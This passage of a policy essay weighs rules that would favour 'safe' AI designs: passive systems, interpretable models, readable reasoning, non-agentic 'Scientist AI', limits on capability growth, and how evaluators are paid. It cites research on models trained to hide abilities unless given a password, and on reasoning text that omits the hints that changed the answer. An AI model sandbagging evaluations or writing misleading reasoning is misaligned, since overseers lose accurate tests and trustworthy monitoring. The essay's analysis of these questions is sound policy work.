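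The other safe harbours depend on judgement. A developer could make a system look weak by arranging for it to do badly on tests. Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) trained language models to hide particular abilities unless the user entered a password, and the models still performed normally elsewhere. A developer could also sell a model as passive and leave customers to connect it to email and payment software. Aguirre's definition is meant to prevent this by requiring a passive system to stay passive "even under modest modification". But a strict reading would exclude most capable general models, since a short program can turn one into an agent.

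### Interpretable and non-agentic designs

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) proposed that, for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A model is interpretable if a person can follow the whole calculation, as with a list of a dozen rules for assessing the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. A regulator could measure this roughly by counting the rules. A company could technically comply with the requirement but defeat its purpose by building a poor interpretable model, so that the opaque one looks necessary, or by feeding an opaque model's output into a short list of rules. An independent team could expose a poor interpretable model by building a better one from the same data.

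No one can yet reduce a large language model to a dozen rules. The nearest equivalent is the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Korbak and colleagues (2025) urged developers to consider how training affects people's ability to monitor that text. A regulator could go further and treat models with readable reasoning more lightly. But readable reasoning can be misleading. When researchers at Anthropic (Chen and colleagues, 2025) slipped hints into questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in only about 25 percent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek R1's did so in 39 percent. Newer models may do better than these early reasoning models, but a rule that rewarded readable text would also encourage developers to train models to produce reassuring text.

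*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and answers questions with probabilities, and doesn't pursue goals of its own. A rule favouring this design would have to favour the absence of goals, for which there is no accepted test. A regulator could check for tools, long-term memory and permission to act, but a customer might still use a system without them as part of an agent, by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve some aim and having a simple program carry out each answer. Bengio and colleagues recognise that such a system could become part of an agent. They also suggest using it as a safeguard, to estimate whether an agent's planned action would cause harm and block it if the risk is too high.

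### Limits on the growth of capability

The draft SAFE AI Act relies more on limits than on rewards. It is still an outline, and its sponsors are seeking comments. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

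The regulated property here is the rate of change. Limiting it through inputs is simpler but easier to get around. If CAISI let a company double its training compute each year, and training efficiency tripled each year as in the earlier example, the company's effective compute could still grow sixfold each year. Limiting capability directly requires tests, and a developer could improve abilities they don't cover or hold back some of a model's ability until the next period. A limit on growth might also suit the leading companies, because it would make it harder for rivals to catch up.

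The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A model that can't act on its own creates little of this liability, so developers would have some reason to limit autonomy even without a formal safe harbour.

Amodei's November outline includes a speed limit on AI systems that develop their successors. According to Common Dreams, he wrote that Anthropic had already delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing development isn't enough and called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control.

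### Can anyone certify a safe AI design?

Chemists can measure a refrigerant's ozone depletion potential, which stays the same over time and across countries, but an AI model's abilities depend on the prompts, tools and further training that people add after release. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) objects that key AI risks still lack agreed methods of evaluation. If regulators reward safety without a good test for it, they may mostly reward companies that are good at passing tests.

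Supporters of design-based rules can reply that an inspector can check some properties without testing a system's behaviour, such as whether it can send messages, spend money or run code. The inspector can also examine the developer's compute records. Aguirre's scheme also puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, because a company that can't make a convincing safety case stays under strict liability. Chemical safety isn't simple to certify either, as the replacements for bisphenol A showed.

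These replies are most convincing for narrow systems. AlphaFold can't run an email account, no matter how someone prompts it. The replies are much less convincing for a general model that is safe only as long as nobody connects it to anything.

### Favouring the wrong design

Britain linked its annual car tax to carbon dioxide emissions in 2001. Diesel cars emit less carbon dioxide per mile than similar petrol cars, and their share of new sales rose from about 14 percent in 2000 to about half by 2011. Other countries' policies and improved engines contributed to the rise, but the tax favored diesels without accounting for their higher emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

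An AI regulator could make a similar mistake. If it favoured small models, it might encourage developers to release many weakly tested ones. If it favoured readable reasoning, it could hold back a design whose reasoning was harder to read but which was easier to control in other ways.

Regulators can limit the damage by rewarding a measured property instead of a named technology, and by revising the measure when they discover a new harm. The Kigali Amendment made such a revision for refrigerants, but almost three decades after the original treaty. That pace would be much too slow for AI. To avoid such a delay, a favoured category could expire after two or three years unless the regulator renewed it, but developers would then have less reason to invest in a design that takes five years to pay off.

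### Who writes the categories

Large companies have the expertise to define what counts as a safe design, but they also have an incentive to choose a definition that fits their own designs. Khan notes that under OpenAI's proposal, the companies would help develop the methods used to evaluate them. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft would let AI companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and said it went further than other leading labs had gone, but considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

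A rule can be good even if a company stands to profit from it. DuPont, then the largest producer of CFCs, came to support international limits in 1986, when it expected to sell the replacements. Its commercial interest helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, but also gave it a reason to prefer HFCs to simpler refrigerants that anyone could make.

How evaluators are chosen and paid may matter more than who proposes the rule. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in a two-year experiment on industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. Under the normal system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely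 report a factory as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally might do less for AI than it did in Gujarat, because auditors there measured smoke and wastewater with standard instruments, while the measurements for AI are themselves in dispute. The changes would also be harder to copy because AI has few qualified evaluators, some of whom used to work for the companies they would assess. But neither change requires agreement on what a safe model is, so a government could adopt both before it chose a favoured category.
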